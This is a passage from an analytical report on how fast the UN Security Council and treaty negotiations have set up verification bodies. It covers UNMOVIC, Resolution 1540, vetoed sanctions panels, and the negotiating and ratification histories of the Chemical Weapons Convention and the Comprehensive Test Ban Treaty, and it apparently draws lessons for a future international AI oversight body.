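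This is the closest case in the record to an experiment, because UNMOVIC dealt with the same country before and after Iraq was threatened with invasion. By the time the Council voted on the new resolution in November 2002, UNMOVIC had existed for 1,057 days without inspecting anything. Iraq had agreed to admit inspectors in September, in response to that threat. The resolution can't have caused this, because the vote came almost eight weeks later. Having staff ready still mattered, because a body founded that November could hardly have started inspections within 19 days, as UNMOVIC did. In less than four months, the inspectors carried out more than 900 inspections and found no chemical or biological weapons. They left on 18 March 2003, the day before the invasion began.

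### Rules for every state, and committees that read reports

The Council's speed is less impressive when its rules bind every UN member, as in Resolutions 1373 and 1540, because neither resolution created an inspectorate. UNSCOM, UNMOVIC and the Syria mission each dealt with only one country.

Resolution 1540 bars states from supporting non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to outlaw such activity and to control the relevant materials through measures such as physical protection, border checks and export licensing. Each government reports the steps it has taken to a committee of all fifteen Council members.

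The Counter-Terrorism Committee had worked in much the same way since 2001. It read each government's report with the help of independent experts, then wrote to the government in confidence to ask for more information, point out gaps in its laws or suggest where to get help. Greenstock said the committee was "not a tribunal for judging States".

Governments had sent the committee 122 reports by 18 January 2002, three weeks after the deadline. Six months after the committee was founded, Greenstock told the UN Security Council that it had received 143 reports and had reviewed and answered those from 62 states. After a year, 174 member states had reported and 17 had not, according to the United Nations (2002). The Secretary-General said in January 2002 that national reports were taking up more than a quarter of the UN's documentation resources, which the UN could not sustain for long.

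These resolutions probably left out inspectors for several reasons. The main duties were to pass and enforce laws, and Resolution 1540 let each state decide which laws were "appropriate" and "effective", so an inspector would have had little to measure against. The IAEA and the OPCW already inspected states under treaties, and the Council promised not to alter their responsibilities. Council members would also have been voting for inspections of themselves. Pakistan held a Council seat in 2004, and its ambassador, Munir Akram, said that it would "not accept any demand for access, much less inspections" of its nuclear facilities. A draft that included inspectors would almost certainly have lost Pakistan's vote, and quite possibly the votes of permanent members with their own weapons laboratories.

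Governments also disagreed about what the 1540 Committee should do with the reports it received. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004), a Chatham House briefing, describes three views. Pakistan said the committee would merely collate the reports and pass them on. Russia expected it to analyse them, and Britain wanted it to help countries compare experience and find out where they needed assistance. The committee worked by consensus, so any member could insist on the narrowest view of its job.

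An American official told the Arms Control Association that Resolution 1540 was the toughest mandate the UN could give, because the Council had adopted it under Chapter VII of the Charter. That fairly describes its legal force, but Britain assured other states that any enforcement would need a new Council decision, which a permanent member could veto.

#### The objection that the Council was legislating

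Before 2001 the Council had used its Chapter VII powers on particular situations, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst identify two exceptions up to 2004, Resolutions 1373 and 1540, which set general rules about a kind of behaviour. Many governments thought that fifteen states should not make law for 191. India accepted that time was short but objected that the Council was both defining the rules and monitoring compliance, and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" It also feared that the Council was upsetting the balance of power with the General Assembly. Some speakers wanted a treaty instead, as with earlier rules on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

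Supporters replied that the threat was too pressing for a treaty. An American official said in Scoop's *UNSC Resolution 1540* that the United States did not believe it had the "luxury" of negotiating for many months or years. Existing treaties also left gaps, since they bound only the states that had joined and contained little about private groups.

The Council's process also gave the resolution some claim to legitimacy. The Council held an unusual open meeting on the draft, at which more than 30 non-members spoke, and then adopted it unanimously, with Pakistan in favour. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst give the Council credit for this, but say that the meeting led to very few changes and that the real negotiations took place in private, at first between the United States and Britain alone. In their view, the test was whether states would keep accepting and carrying out such resolutions.

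The argument from urgency was stronger in 2001, when an attack had just happened, than in 2004, when the permanent members spent months on the draft before showing it to anyone else. Still, seven months was far less than the CWC had taken. The reporting figures suggest that most governments accepted the Council's authority to require reports from them. They don't show that governments would accept inspectors on the same authority, and a body founded to oversee AI in every country would need that acceptance to do more than read reports.

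### Bodies that permanent members ended or blocked

The Security Council can found a body quickly and later fail to renew it. The United States and Russia both supported the Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015, but Russia rejected its findings when it put some of the blame for chemical attacks on the Syrian government, Russia's ally. Sanders-Zakre reports in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* that Russia vetoed a renewal on 24 October 2017 and another on 16 November, although each had eleven votes in favour. The next day Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the mechanism by 30 days, and it closed after two years of full operation.

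The Council's expert panel on North Korea lasted much longer. The Council founded it in 2009 to investigate breaches of its sanctions and, by the American account, renewed it unanimously for 14 years. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed another renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, Russia called the panel biased and the sanctions out of date, while the United States said the panel had started to report on Russia's own violations.

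A panel of experts meant to monitor UN sanctions on Iran never started work. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the return of the sanctions on 27 September 2025, which also restored the panel for a year. The Secretary-General proposed members, but Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that appointments required consensus in the Council, which its members never reached. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the panel's renewal, arguing that the sanctions themselves had lapsed. According to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), an American diplomat called the vetoes part of a broader effort to prevent expert monitoring of sanctions, and pointed to delayed or refused expert appointments for Yemen and the Central African Republic.

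All three mandates had expiry dates, so any permanent member could end the body by vetoing its renewal. UNSCOM had no expiry date, so ending it took a new Council decision, which the United States or Britain could have vetoed. An expiry date therefore determines whether a veto can end a body or keep it in place, though even a permanent mandate would not have given the Iran panel any members.

Governments can replace some of the monitoring they lose to a veto. Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own team in October 2024 to monitor the North Korea sanctions. In a letter to the Council, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (2025) said its first report was dated 29 May 2025, which was 14 months after the veto. The team described itself as filling a gap, not replacing the panel. Neither Russia nor China is a member.

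### What a table of founding dates leaves out

The table omits proposals that the Council never adopted, however long their supporters waited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments propose ten bodies and the Council founds four of them, in 60 days on average. That average would mislead a government planning an eleventh body, because on this record its proposal has a six in ten chance of never being adopted.

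Adding vetoed drafts would correct only part of the error, because sponsors often give up before a vote. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain failed to win support for a further resolution on Iraq and never put it to a vote, so there was no veto to count. The table also has no row for subjects on which the Council has only held meetings, such as AI. The date of the table matters too, since in 2001 the entry for UNMOVIC's first inspection would have been blank.

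Treaties that no forum agrees to negotiate also go uncounted. But treaties that stall after adoption are counted, such as the nuclear test ban, which has waited thirty years to enter into force. Comparing the usual founding times of the two routes therefore means comparing the Council's successes with a treaty record that includes some failed treaties.

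## Negotiating the text: twelve years for the chemical weapons treaty, under three for the test ban

Negotiating the text of the CWC took almost twelve and a half years, from the first working group in March 1980 to adoption on 3 September 1992. The CTBT took two years and seven months, from January 1994 to September 1996. Diplomats negotiated both treaties in the Conference on Disarmament under much the same rules, so the rules can't explain the difference.

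Verification may be slow to design, since negotiators have to settle what inspectors may see, how often and with whose permission. Or governments may be slow to decide that they want a treaty, and then agree on the text quickly once they do. The distinction matters because experts can start work on a verification system early, but they can't control when Moscow or Washington decides it wants a treaty.

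### The Conference's procedure

In 1989 the Conference had 40 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers, and 35 others. All except China belonged to a Western, a Socialist or a non-aligned group. In *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban, Johnson (2009) explains that each member treats the consensus rule as a veto over agendas and chairmen as well as treaty texts. An objecting government need not give its reasons or even its name, because its group's coordinator can report that the group has no consensus.

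The veto also covers who may take part in the talks. Bernauer records that in 1989 an Arab member kept Israel out of the chemical weapons committee, and that Iraq joined only after Iran stopped objecting.

Negotiating groups last for one annual session, so members had to re-establish the chemical weapons group in 1981, 1982 and 1983, each time by consensus. Any member could therefore have stopped the talks by withholding its agreement at the start of a session. From 1984, the chair passed to a different country every year.

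Delegations carried their progress from one year to the next in a "rolling text", a draft treaty that bound nobody. Wording that everyone accepted appeared as plain text. Where delegations had rival proposals, or even one delegation objected, they could put the passage in square brackets and record reservations in footnotes. New wording usually began in an informal paper, moved to an appendix as a basis for further work, and later went into the draft itself. The brackets let negotiators agree on most of an article without settling all of it, but they also made it easy to keep a dispute open for years.

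### Chemical weapons: the years before there was a draft

Chemical weapons came onto the agenda in 1968, while the United States was using herbicides and tear gas in Indochina. Western governments wanted to deal with biological weapons first. They argued that a ban on biological weapons would not need strict verification, because the weapons had little military value, but that a chemical ban would. The Soviet Union and its allies insisted on a single treaty until March 1971, when they gave way. Negotiators then agreed on a biological weapons text with no verification measures, which the UN General Assembly endorsed that December.

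Bernauer doubts the official reasoning. Armed forces thought chemical weapons were useful and were reluctant to give them up, so verification may have been partly an excuse for leaving them out.

Three drafts followed in the 1970s. The Socialist group's draft of 1972 included almost no international verification. Japan's draft of 1974 called for a partial ban at first, to be widened as verification methods improved. Britain's draft of 1976 included inspections but did not clearly define a chemical weapon. From 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union also held separate talks and agreed that the ban should be comprehensive. They suspended the talks in 1980 as relations between them worsened.

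That March the Conference set up its working group, but only to "define, through substantive examination" the issues for negotiation, according to *Genesis and Historical Development* by the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, the Indian agency responsible for the treaty. The group developed 18 elements for a future treaty in 1981, and its chairman proposed 24 in 1982. The group had no authority to draft the treaty until 1984.

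The main dispute was over inspections. Western governments wanted them to be mandatory, while the Soviet Union wanted each state to rely chiefly on its own means of checking and to be free to refuse inspectors. In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted routine inspections of the destruction of weapons stocks and of one small production plant per country, but not inspections of civilian industry or mandatory inspections requested by another state. In 1983 the United States held a workshop at a site in Utah where it was testing ways to destroy chemical weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 50 diplomats from 30 countries came, but the Soviet Union and all its Warsaw Pact allies except Romania stayed away.

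### Inspections on demand, from 1984 to 1987

George H. W. Bush, then American vice president, presented a complete draft treaty in Geneva on 18 April 1984. Its most contentious provision allowed what negotiators called challenge inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection of a government site, and the suspected state would get 48 hours' notice and could not refuse. A panel of five countries, including both superpowers, would decide whether to send the inspectors.

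The draft let governments refuse inspections of private sites, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. This would have favoured countries with a large private chemical industry. In 1986 the United States removed this right of refusal for private plants that supplied the government, but the Soviet Union wanted it removed for all private plants, including those of American companies abroad.

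The Soviet Union dismissed the draft immediately, but that year the Conference used it as the basis for the rolling text's structure, which changed little afterwards. Delegations could now see which articles they agreed on.

Negotiators made only modest progress over the next two years. In 1985 Sweden proposed sorting chemicals into three categories by the risk of their use in weapons, with separate rules for each. The finished treaty has three such lists, with the strictest controls on chemicals that have few peaceful uses. At the time, governments still disagreed, largely by bloc, on whether states should declare where their weapons were as soon as the treaty came into force or only just before destroying them.

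The Soviet position began to change under Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1986 he agreed to early declarations of stockpiles, and on 6 August 1987 his foreign minister told the Conference that the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal. That October, delegates toured a Soviet chemical weapons installation at Shikhany and looked at its munitions.

Negotiators made quick progress on the text after this. By the end of the 1987 session, they had largely agreed on how inspectors would check the destruction of weapons. In 1988 the two superpowers submitted a joint proposal on eliminating weapons factories. The other members accepted it and almost completed that part of the draft.

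### Trial inspections and the American reserve

Agreeing in principle to inspections also gave negotiators more to design. Bernauer notes that in 1987 their attention began to move from military questions to industrial ones, above all how to check that civilian plants were not making weapons. Inspectors would be entering commercial factories that had trade secrets to protect.

In 1988 the Conference decided that countries should test the procedures on their own plants. The United States inspected a private chemical plant over three days in February 1989, and many other countries, from every political group, carried out similar trials. The committee reviewed the results that year. It also added an annex on confidential information and published a draft protocol for inspections. Some plants that could make chemical weapons still fell outside the draft's rules on declaration and monitoring.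 West Germany and Britain proposed extra checks to cover them, but the negotiators reached no agreement.

The technical work advanced, but Bernauer found no significant progress in 1989 on any of the major political issues, which included the order in which states would destroy their stocks and the rules for challenge inspections.

This time much of the difficulty came from the United States. In December 1987 it had begun assembling a new kind of shell that kept two less dangerous chemicals apart until firing. In September 1989 President Bush offered to destroy 98 per cent of the American stockpile within eight years of the treaty taking effect, but to give up the last 2 per cent only when every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. Newspapers reported that his government also wanted to continue production after the treaty took effect. France had asked for something similar in 1987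 but withdrew the request after almost every other delegation objected.

On 1 June 1990, Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and cut their countries' declared stocks to 5,000 tons by 2002, with on-site inspections. That still left a sizeable reserve. On 13 May 1991, ten weeks after the fighting in the Gulf stopped, Bush committed the United States to destroying all its stocks within ten years of the treaty's entry into force, and to giving up chemical weapons even in retaliation. He also asked the Conference to set a target date for finishing the treaty and to stay in continuous session if necessary.

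The dates fit SIPRI's view that the Gulf War made the final agreement possible, but the war wasn't the only cause, since the superpowers had reached their own agreement two months before Iraq invaded Kuwait. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* says the talks intensified after the American draft of 1984 and sped up late in the decade because of the chemical attacks in the earlier Iran–Iraq War.

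### The chairman's text of 1992

In January 1992 the Conference told its committee to aim for a final agreement that year, under a mandate that no longer excluded final drafting. The committee met 32 times between 24 January and 26 August, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992).

Its chairman, the German ambassador Adolf von Wagner, stopped waiting for delegations to remove the brackets. On 18 May he circulated a paper that combined the agreed passages with proposed solutions to the disputed ones. On 9 June he assigned an ambassador to negotiate each open question, with named "main advocates" from other delegations. A British ambassador ran the talks on challenge inspections, with the ambassadors of Pakistan and France as advocates. On 22 June von Wagner issued a full treaty text. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention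 on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) ran to about 174 pages. Governments studied it during the recess, and von Wagner presented a revised version on 10 August.

Many delegations were unhappy. Fourteen developing countries, including China, India and Iran, had submitted joint amendments in July. Mexico complained that "an arbitrarily fixed date" had cut off the real negotiations, but wanted the text approved because delay might endanger what negotiators had achieved. Cuba regretted that the treaty did not deal properly with herbicides, but decided not to break the consensus. Another delegation would not endorse the draft because developing countries would still face export controls, but said it would not block it.

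In practice, consensus meant that no government was willing to be the one that stopped the treaty. Von Wagner said that every delegation was equally unhappy with the make-up of the new agency's executive council, which he saw as a kind of balance. The Conference adopted the convention on 3 September, the last day of its 1992 session.

### How much of the twelve years went on design

| Period | Length | What held up the treaty |
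|---|---|---|
| March 1980 to April 1984 | 4.1 years | The working group can't draft, and the Soviet Union rejects mandatory challenge inspections |
| April 1984 to August 1987 | 3.3 years | Drafting begins, but the Soviet Union still rejects them |
| August 1987 to May 1991 | 3.8 years | Inspections of industry need designing, and the United States wants to keep some weapons |
| May 1991 to September 1992 | 1.3 years | Negotiators settle the remaining disputes and finish the text |

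For the first 7.4 years, about 60 per cent of the total, technical work could not have produced a treaty because one superpower rejected inspections that the other considered essential. Negotiators spent most of the last 1.3 years completing the text, though some of the remaining disputes were still political.

The 3.8 years in between are harder to assign. Design accounts for about five of the twelve and a half years if it was the real obstacle throughout that period, but for little more than one if the obstacle was the American position. Splitting the 3.8 years evenly between the two gives design just over three years, a quarter of the total.

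But while they waited, negotiators did useful technical work that would have taken time in any case, such as work on the structure of the draft and the Swedish categories. If the superpowers had agreed on the essentials in 1980, a treaty with these inspections might have taken four or five years. That is a rough guess, and it assumes that governments would have paid for trial inspections before they knew there would be a treaty.

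### The test ban: forty years of attempts

The formal talks on the CTBT took under three years, but the General Assembly adopted the treaty more than 42 years after India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing on 2 April 1954.

As early as 1958, scientists from both Cold War blocs outlined a way to verify a test ban. They met in Geneva for just over seven weeks in July and August and proposed a network to detect seismic waves, radio signals, sound waves and radioactive debris, backed by on-site inspections of suspicious events. They believed the system could identify explosions as small as one to five kilotons. The network that signatories built after 1996 uses a similar mix of seismic, underwater and low-frequency sound sensors, and detectors for radioactive particles and gases.

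That October, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States opened talks on a total ban. American weapons scientists, led by Edward Teller, then published studies of how a country might hide an underground test, and Johnson argues they did so to undermine the talks. By 1960 the American government was offering only a partial ban. In July 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the three governments met in Moscow and put verification aside. Three weeks later they signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

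The same three countries tried again from 1977. The Soviet Union moved towards the Western position on inspections, but American weapons laboratories and military chiefs argued that the Soviets could still cheat with small explosions. They also said they needed occasional tests to be sure old warheads worked. President Jimmy Carter reduced his proposal to a three-year ban that permitted tiny explosions. The talks stopped after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election.

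The argument about cheating had some basis, because a total ban covers explosions far smaller than one kiloton, the bottom of the 1958 experts' range. But the argument weakened as monitoring improved. In the late 1980s an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences placed seismic stations around each other's main test sites. Over 14 months they showed that nearby stations could detect a one-kiloton explosion even if the tester tried to muffle it. Afterwards, by Johnson's account, the laboratories argued less about verification and more about the safety and reliability of the arsenal. Johnson had coordinated Greenpeace's campaign against testing, so she was judging the laboratories' motives as an opponent. Even so, the change of argument suggests that verification was not their only objection, since better monitoring should otherwise have made them more willing to accept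 a ban.

The Conference on Disarmament had maintained a Group of Scientific Experts since 1976 to work on seismic monitoring. Governments could keep the group going without agreeing on a test ban, and when formal talks began, negotiators had almost two decades of its work to draw on.

### The test ban: from mandate to vote

The political change came in less than two years. The Soviet Union suspended testing in October 1991, and France did so in April 1992. That autumn the US Congress added a nine-month suspension to a spending bill and set September 1996 as the target for a treaty. President Bush disliked the provision but signed the bill, which also paid for projects he wanted before an election. Bill Clinton extended the suspension on 3 July 1993, and 38 days later the Conference agreed to negotiate a treaty.

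Talks on the test ban opened on 25 January 1994 with one working group on verification and another on legal questions, including what the treaty would ban. Six months later, delegations were close to agreeing on monitoring technologies but not on the ban itself. The nuclear powers wanted exceptions for small tests but, according to reports from the talks, could not agree on a size limit. The United States wanted to permit explosions equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tonnes and France 100 to 300 tonnes. China wanted to exempt nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation.

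In the summer of 1994 the test ban negotiators had nearly settled the wording of standard legal articles, such as those on signature and the settlement of disputes, but their verification text was still a collection of proposals. Agreeing on which sensors to use had been easier than drafting the treaty language for them.

Some governments also wanted the talks to go slowly. France hoped to put off big decisions until after its presidential election in May 1995, and China was still testing. The committee's first chairman, Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, planned to speed up the talks in mid-1994 with a complete text that had no brackets marking disputed wording. France threatened to walk out, and Britain and China also opposed him. Even some non-aligned delegations thought it was too soon. He dropped the plan and asked instead for a compendium of everyone's proposals, which came to 93 pages.

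Von Wagner had succeeded with the same method in the same forum two years earlier. His draft was more mature after a decade of work, which must have helped. But he also had the United States pressing for a treaty within the year, whereas Marín Bosch faced three nuclear powers that preferred to wait.

The dispute over small tests ended in August 1995, when France and the United States committed to a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. In 1996 China dropped its demand that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions, in return for a promise that governments could reconsider the question later. That year the committee's new chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, produced a complete text.

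India then blocked the draft, objecting that it set no date by which the nuclear powers had to disarm and refusing to be one of the 44 states whose ratification it required. India's objection also kept the Conference from sending the text to the General Assembly, so Australia and other supporters took it there themselves. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September in resolution 50/245, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*.

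Bypassing India took only about a month after the talks in Geneva ended. Johnson argues that the consensus rule generally serves the major powers, which put pressure on smaller objectors when they want a result. India withstood the pressure, and the major powers changed forums. They could not make India sign, though, and the treaty still lacks its signature and ratification, among others.

### Slow design or slow agreement

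Most of the evidence suggests that the talks were slow because governments took long to agree, rather than because the treaties took long to design. In both negotiations the big advances followed decisions by governments at home, and the OPCW (2020) likewise describes the chemical weapons talks as moving "in fits and starts" with political changes. In 1989 and again in 1994, experts made progress on verification while governments were stuck on what to ban or when to disarm. Once there was a deadline, both texts were finished at or shortly before it: the CWC on the last day of the session, and the CTBT 20 days before the date in the American law of 1992. That timing would be very unlikely if design alone had set the pace.

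The treaties that did without a new inspectorate are the best evidence on the other side.

| Treaty | Last major political obstacle removed | Text agreed | Time between | International verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | July 1963: three powers put verification aside | August 1963 | 3 weeks | None |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1967: superpowers submit identical drafts | June 1968 | 10 months | By the IAEA, which already existed |
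| Biological weapons ban | March 1971: Soviet Union accepts a separate treaty | December 1971 | 9 months | None |
| CWC | May 1991: United States gives up its reserve | September 1992 | 16 months | Inspections by a new agency |
| CTBT | August 1995: France and the United States accept a total ban | September 1996 | 13 months | Sensors and inspections by a new agency |

The treaties with new inspection systems took longer to finish, even though experts had been preparing those systems for years. The table probably understates the difference, because it covers only the final stage, after most of the design was done. It also makes political agreement look more decisive than it was, because one can pick out a final concession in any completed negotiation and measure from it. For instance, China's concession on peaceful explosions came after the date given for the CTBT.

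The CWC took five years, rather than 16 months, if the count starts in 1987, when the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections. Negotiators should expect something closer to five years if they begin with an agreed principle but no tested procedures for inspecting private companies. The CTBT's 13 months are realistic only for governments that have already paid a standing group of experts to do the groundwork.

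## Ratification and entry into force: any 65 states against 44 named ones

The CWC needed ratification by any 65 states, and it entered into force just over four years after it opened for signature. The CTBT can enter into force only once 44 named states have ratified it, and the number that have done so is now one lower than at the start of 2023.

### The two clauses

The US State Department's *Article XXI Entry into Force* gives the CWC's rule. The CTBT's rule, Article XIV, is in *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report by Acronym, a British disarmament group that followed the talks.

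| | CWC, Article XXI | CTBT, Article XIV |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifications required | 65, from any states | All 44 states listed in Annex 2 |
| Wait after the last one required | 180 days | 180 days |
| Earliest possible date | Two years after opening for signature | Two years after opening for signature |
| If too few states ratify | No provision | After three years, the states that have ratified can hold a conference on how to speed things up |

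The 44 states all belonged to the Conference on Disarmament in June 1996, took part in its session that year, and appeared on IAEA lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors.

The conference of ratifying states decides by consensus and cannot waive the requirement. Its members also cannot use the treaty's amendment procedure to shorten the list, because that procedure is available only once the treaty is in force.

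### How the CWC reached 65

In Paris, 130 states signed the CWC between 13 and 15 January 1993. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the dates on which they and later signatories ratified it in its entry *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*.

| Period | Ratifications | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 4 | 4 |
| 1994 | 15 | 19 |
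| 1995 | 28 | 47 |
| January to October 1996 | 18 | 65 |
| November 1996 to 24 April 1997 | 10 | 75 |
| 25 to 28 April 1997 | 12 | 87 |

The treaty could have entered into force as early as 13 January 1995 if 65 states had ratified it by mid-July 1994, but only nine had. Domestic legal work probably explains part of the slow start, since each member has to make the ban binding on its own citizens and companies.

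Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, about three years and nine and a half months after the treaty opened for signature. The treaty entered into force 180 days later, on 29 April 1997.

The CWC entered into force less than four and a third years after signature, and six months of that was the fixed delay after Hungary's ratification. The figure of five years that people sometimes give is roughly right only if the count starts when the text was adopted in September 1992.

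Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only France and Britain were among the first 65 states to ratify. The missing members included the United States and Russia, which had the largest declared stocks of chemical weapons.

### The American deadline

In November 1993 President Clinton sent the treaty to the US Senate, where approval required two-thirds of the votes. A year later the Republicans won control of the Senate, and Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, became chairman of the committee that handled it. The Senate planned to vote in September 1996, but the administration asked for a postponement after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, came out against the treaty.

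Hungary ratified seven weeks later, which gave the Senate a deadline of 29 April 1997. From that date the treaty's members would choose the new agency's executive council, hire its inspectors, and restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty. If the United States had not joined by then, it would have no say in the agency's early decisions, and American chemical companies would eventually lose sales.

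Helms and his allies argued that nobody could verify the ban and that the most dangerous countries would ignore it. They wanted the United States to wait until Russia and several hostile states had ratified. The Senate voted down those conditions, accepted 28 others, and approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. One of the accepted conditions barred inspectors from sending samples out of the United States for analysis, so the supporters accepted somewhat weaker inspections to win their majority.

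The United States and China both ratified the next day, and China called on the countries with the largest arsenals to join without delay. SIPRI (1997) had counted 74 ratifications on 15 April. Thirteen more states ratified in the two weeks before the treaty took effect, twelve of them in the last four days.

That rush suggests that the date itself led governments to ratify sooner. Under the CWC's rule, a government that missed the deadline did not stop the treaty from taking effect, but it had no say in the agency's first decisions.

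Russia ratified on 5 November 1997 and became a member 30 days later, about seven months after the treaty took effect. The treaty therefore began without the country that had the most chemical weapons. Pakistan and Iran had ratified in the eight days before Russia did. Nobody can show that Russia joined because the treaty was already in force, but the risk Helms described, that the United States would be bound while Russia stayed out, lasted only until December.

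### Why the test ban names 44 states

For the first two years of the test ban talks, diplomats paid little attention to entry into force. Most expected to settle it easily at the end, but Acronym says they were completely wrong.

Many negotiators, including India's and Australia's, favored a simple number of ratifications, as in the CWC. The United States suggested 40 states plus the five declared nuclear powers. Russia and China proposed an IAEA list of 68 countries that had or once had nuclear reactors, while Britain and France preferred the 61 members of the newly enlarged Conference on Disarmament.

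Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt all insisted that the treaty should not enter into force until every country thought able to test a nuclear weapon had ratified it. Those countries were the five declared nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. The long lists of 61 or 68 countries were meant to include these eight without singling them out.

The five governments understandably worried that they would give up testing while a rival remained free to continue. But each could have protected itself by waiting to ratify until its rivals had, as Helms wanted the United States to do with the CWC. Naming the states in the treaty went further by putting pressure on India in particular and stopping everyone else from going ahead without the holdouts.

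The dispute peaked in the last weeks of the talks. On 28 May 1996 Ramaker, the committee's chairman, put a British proposal into his draft treaty. The proposal required ratification by 37 countries that were to host certain monitoring stations or laboratories. India called this coercion and withdrew its stations from the network.

On 20 June Ramaker offered a compromise. The strict list would apply for five years. If some listed states had not ratified by then, but at least 75 states had, the treaty would enter into force 180 days later. Any of those 75 or more states could instead ask for a conference, which could bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds majority. A state that disagreed could suspend its own membership until all the listed states had joined.

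By this time France, the United States and most other delegations wanted some way to bring the treaty into force without a holdout. Russia and Britain rejected the compromise outright, and they and China opposed any kind of waiver. At the last committee meeting, Britain's ambassador reportedly said that the treaty concerned only the eight countries, and that the others were there to share the cost of verification. Japan warned that it would stop paying for a preparatory commission if the treaty's entry into force was unreasonably delayed.

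Ramaker gave way to the three nuclear powers. His final text of 28 June contained the present list of 44 states. The list was based on reactors, so India could not get off it by withdrawing monitoring stations. He assured India that the clause put no legal obligation on states that did not join. India vetoed the text in Geneva anyway, and Acronym calls the clause India's "cause (or excuse)" for the veto.

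The strict rule may have been necessary to get a treaty in 1996, since Russia, Britain and China might have refused a looser rule. Of the five governments that had demanded it, only Britain has a ratification in place today. China and Egypt signed but never ratified, Pakistan never signed, and Russia ratified but later withdrew its ratification.

### The test ban in late 2026

The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) counts 188 signatures. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the treaty on 7 July, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But Tonga is not one of the 44 named states, so its ratification did not bring entry into force any closer. The treaty still needs ratifications from nine of the 44.

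| State | Position |
|---|---|
| India, North Korea, Pakistan | Never signed |
| China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States | Signed but never ratified |
| Russia | Ratified in 2000, revoked its ratification in 2023 |

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Supporters needed two-thirds of the votes and got fewer than half. The Senate had approved the CWC two and a half years earlier, also under Republican control. One difference was that rejecting the test ban didn't shut the United States out of anything. The treaty could not enter into force without India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had not signed it, so senators faced no deadline like the one in April 1997.

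The entry clause, though, was probably not the main reason for the defeat. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, but it meant to keep its nuclear weapons, and many senators doubted that it could maintain them without tests.

Russia revoked its ratification on 2 November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. The total number of ratifications hardly changed, because Papua New Guinea ratified the following March. NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* notes that Papua New Guinea would have been the 179th state to ratify if Russia had not withdrawn its ratification. Among the 44 states required for entry into force, the number of ratifications fell from 36 to 35. Some sources still list eight missing states because they omit Russia.

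The ratifying states last held their conference on entry into force in New York on 26 September 2025. CTBTO's *Rapport de la Conférence* (2025) lists China, Egypt, Iran and Israel among the participants, but not the United States or Russia. In the final declaration, the delegates expressed concern that the prospect of entry into force was still unclear, and regretted that the missing states had made no progress for many years and that one of them had withdrawn its ratification. They urged all nine to ratify, which is about all the treaty lets them do. During the 1996 talks, some delegates had already dismissed this kind of meeting as a "handwringing conference".

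The US government has accused Russia and China of conducting very small nuclear tests, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". One accusation concerns a June 2020 event at Lop Nur, China's former test site. The Arms Control Association says the seismic data are inconclusive. An inspection on the ground might settle the question, but inspectors have no right to visit until the treaty is in force. After that, the executive council would have 96 hours to decide on a request, and 30 of its 51 members would have to vote in favour.

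### If the treaties had exchanged rules

The CWC succeeded, but it would still not be in force if it had required ratification by the 44 states that the CTBT names. Of those states, 27 had joined by the day Hungary ratified, and 32 by 29 April 1997. The Democratic Republic of the Congo became the 41st in October 2005, and none has joined since. Israel signed on the first day but has never ratified, and Egypt and North Korea have not signed.

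Under the CTBT's rule, the CWC would still not be in force. It has 193 members, according to the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, but three absent governments would have blocked it. This assumes that the three would still have stayed out if the treaty had depended on them. They might have given in to the extra pressure, but the test ban's history makes that doubtful, since all three are also among the states whose ratifications it still lacks.

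The CTBT would easily meet the CWC's requirement of 65 ratifications, since it has 179. That is also more than twice the 75 in Ramaker's compromise of 20 June 1996, under which the treaty could have entered into force from March 2002.

It would then have had a permanent agency with the right to inspect its members' territory, but inspectors would still have no right to go to Lop Nur, because China has not ratified. Requiring a set number of ratifications, from any states, lets an agency start sooner but doesn't give it access to countries that stay out. It may give those countries more reason to join, as it seems to have done for the United States in 1997.

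### A worked example

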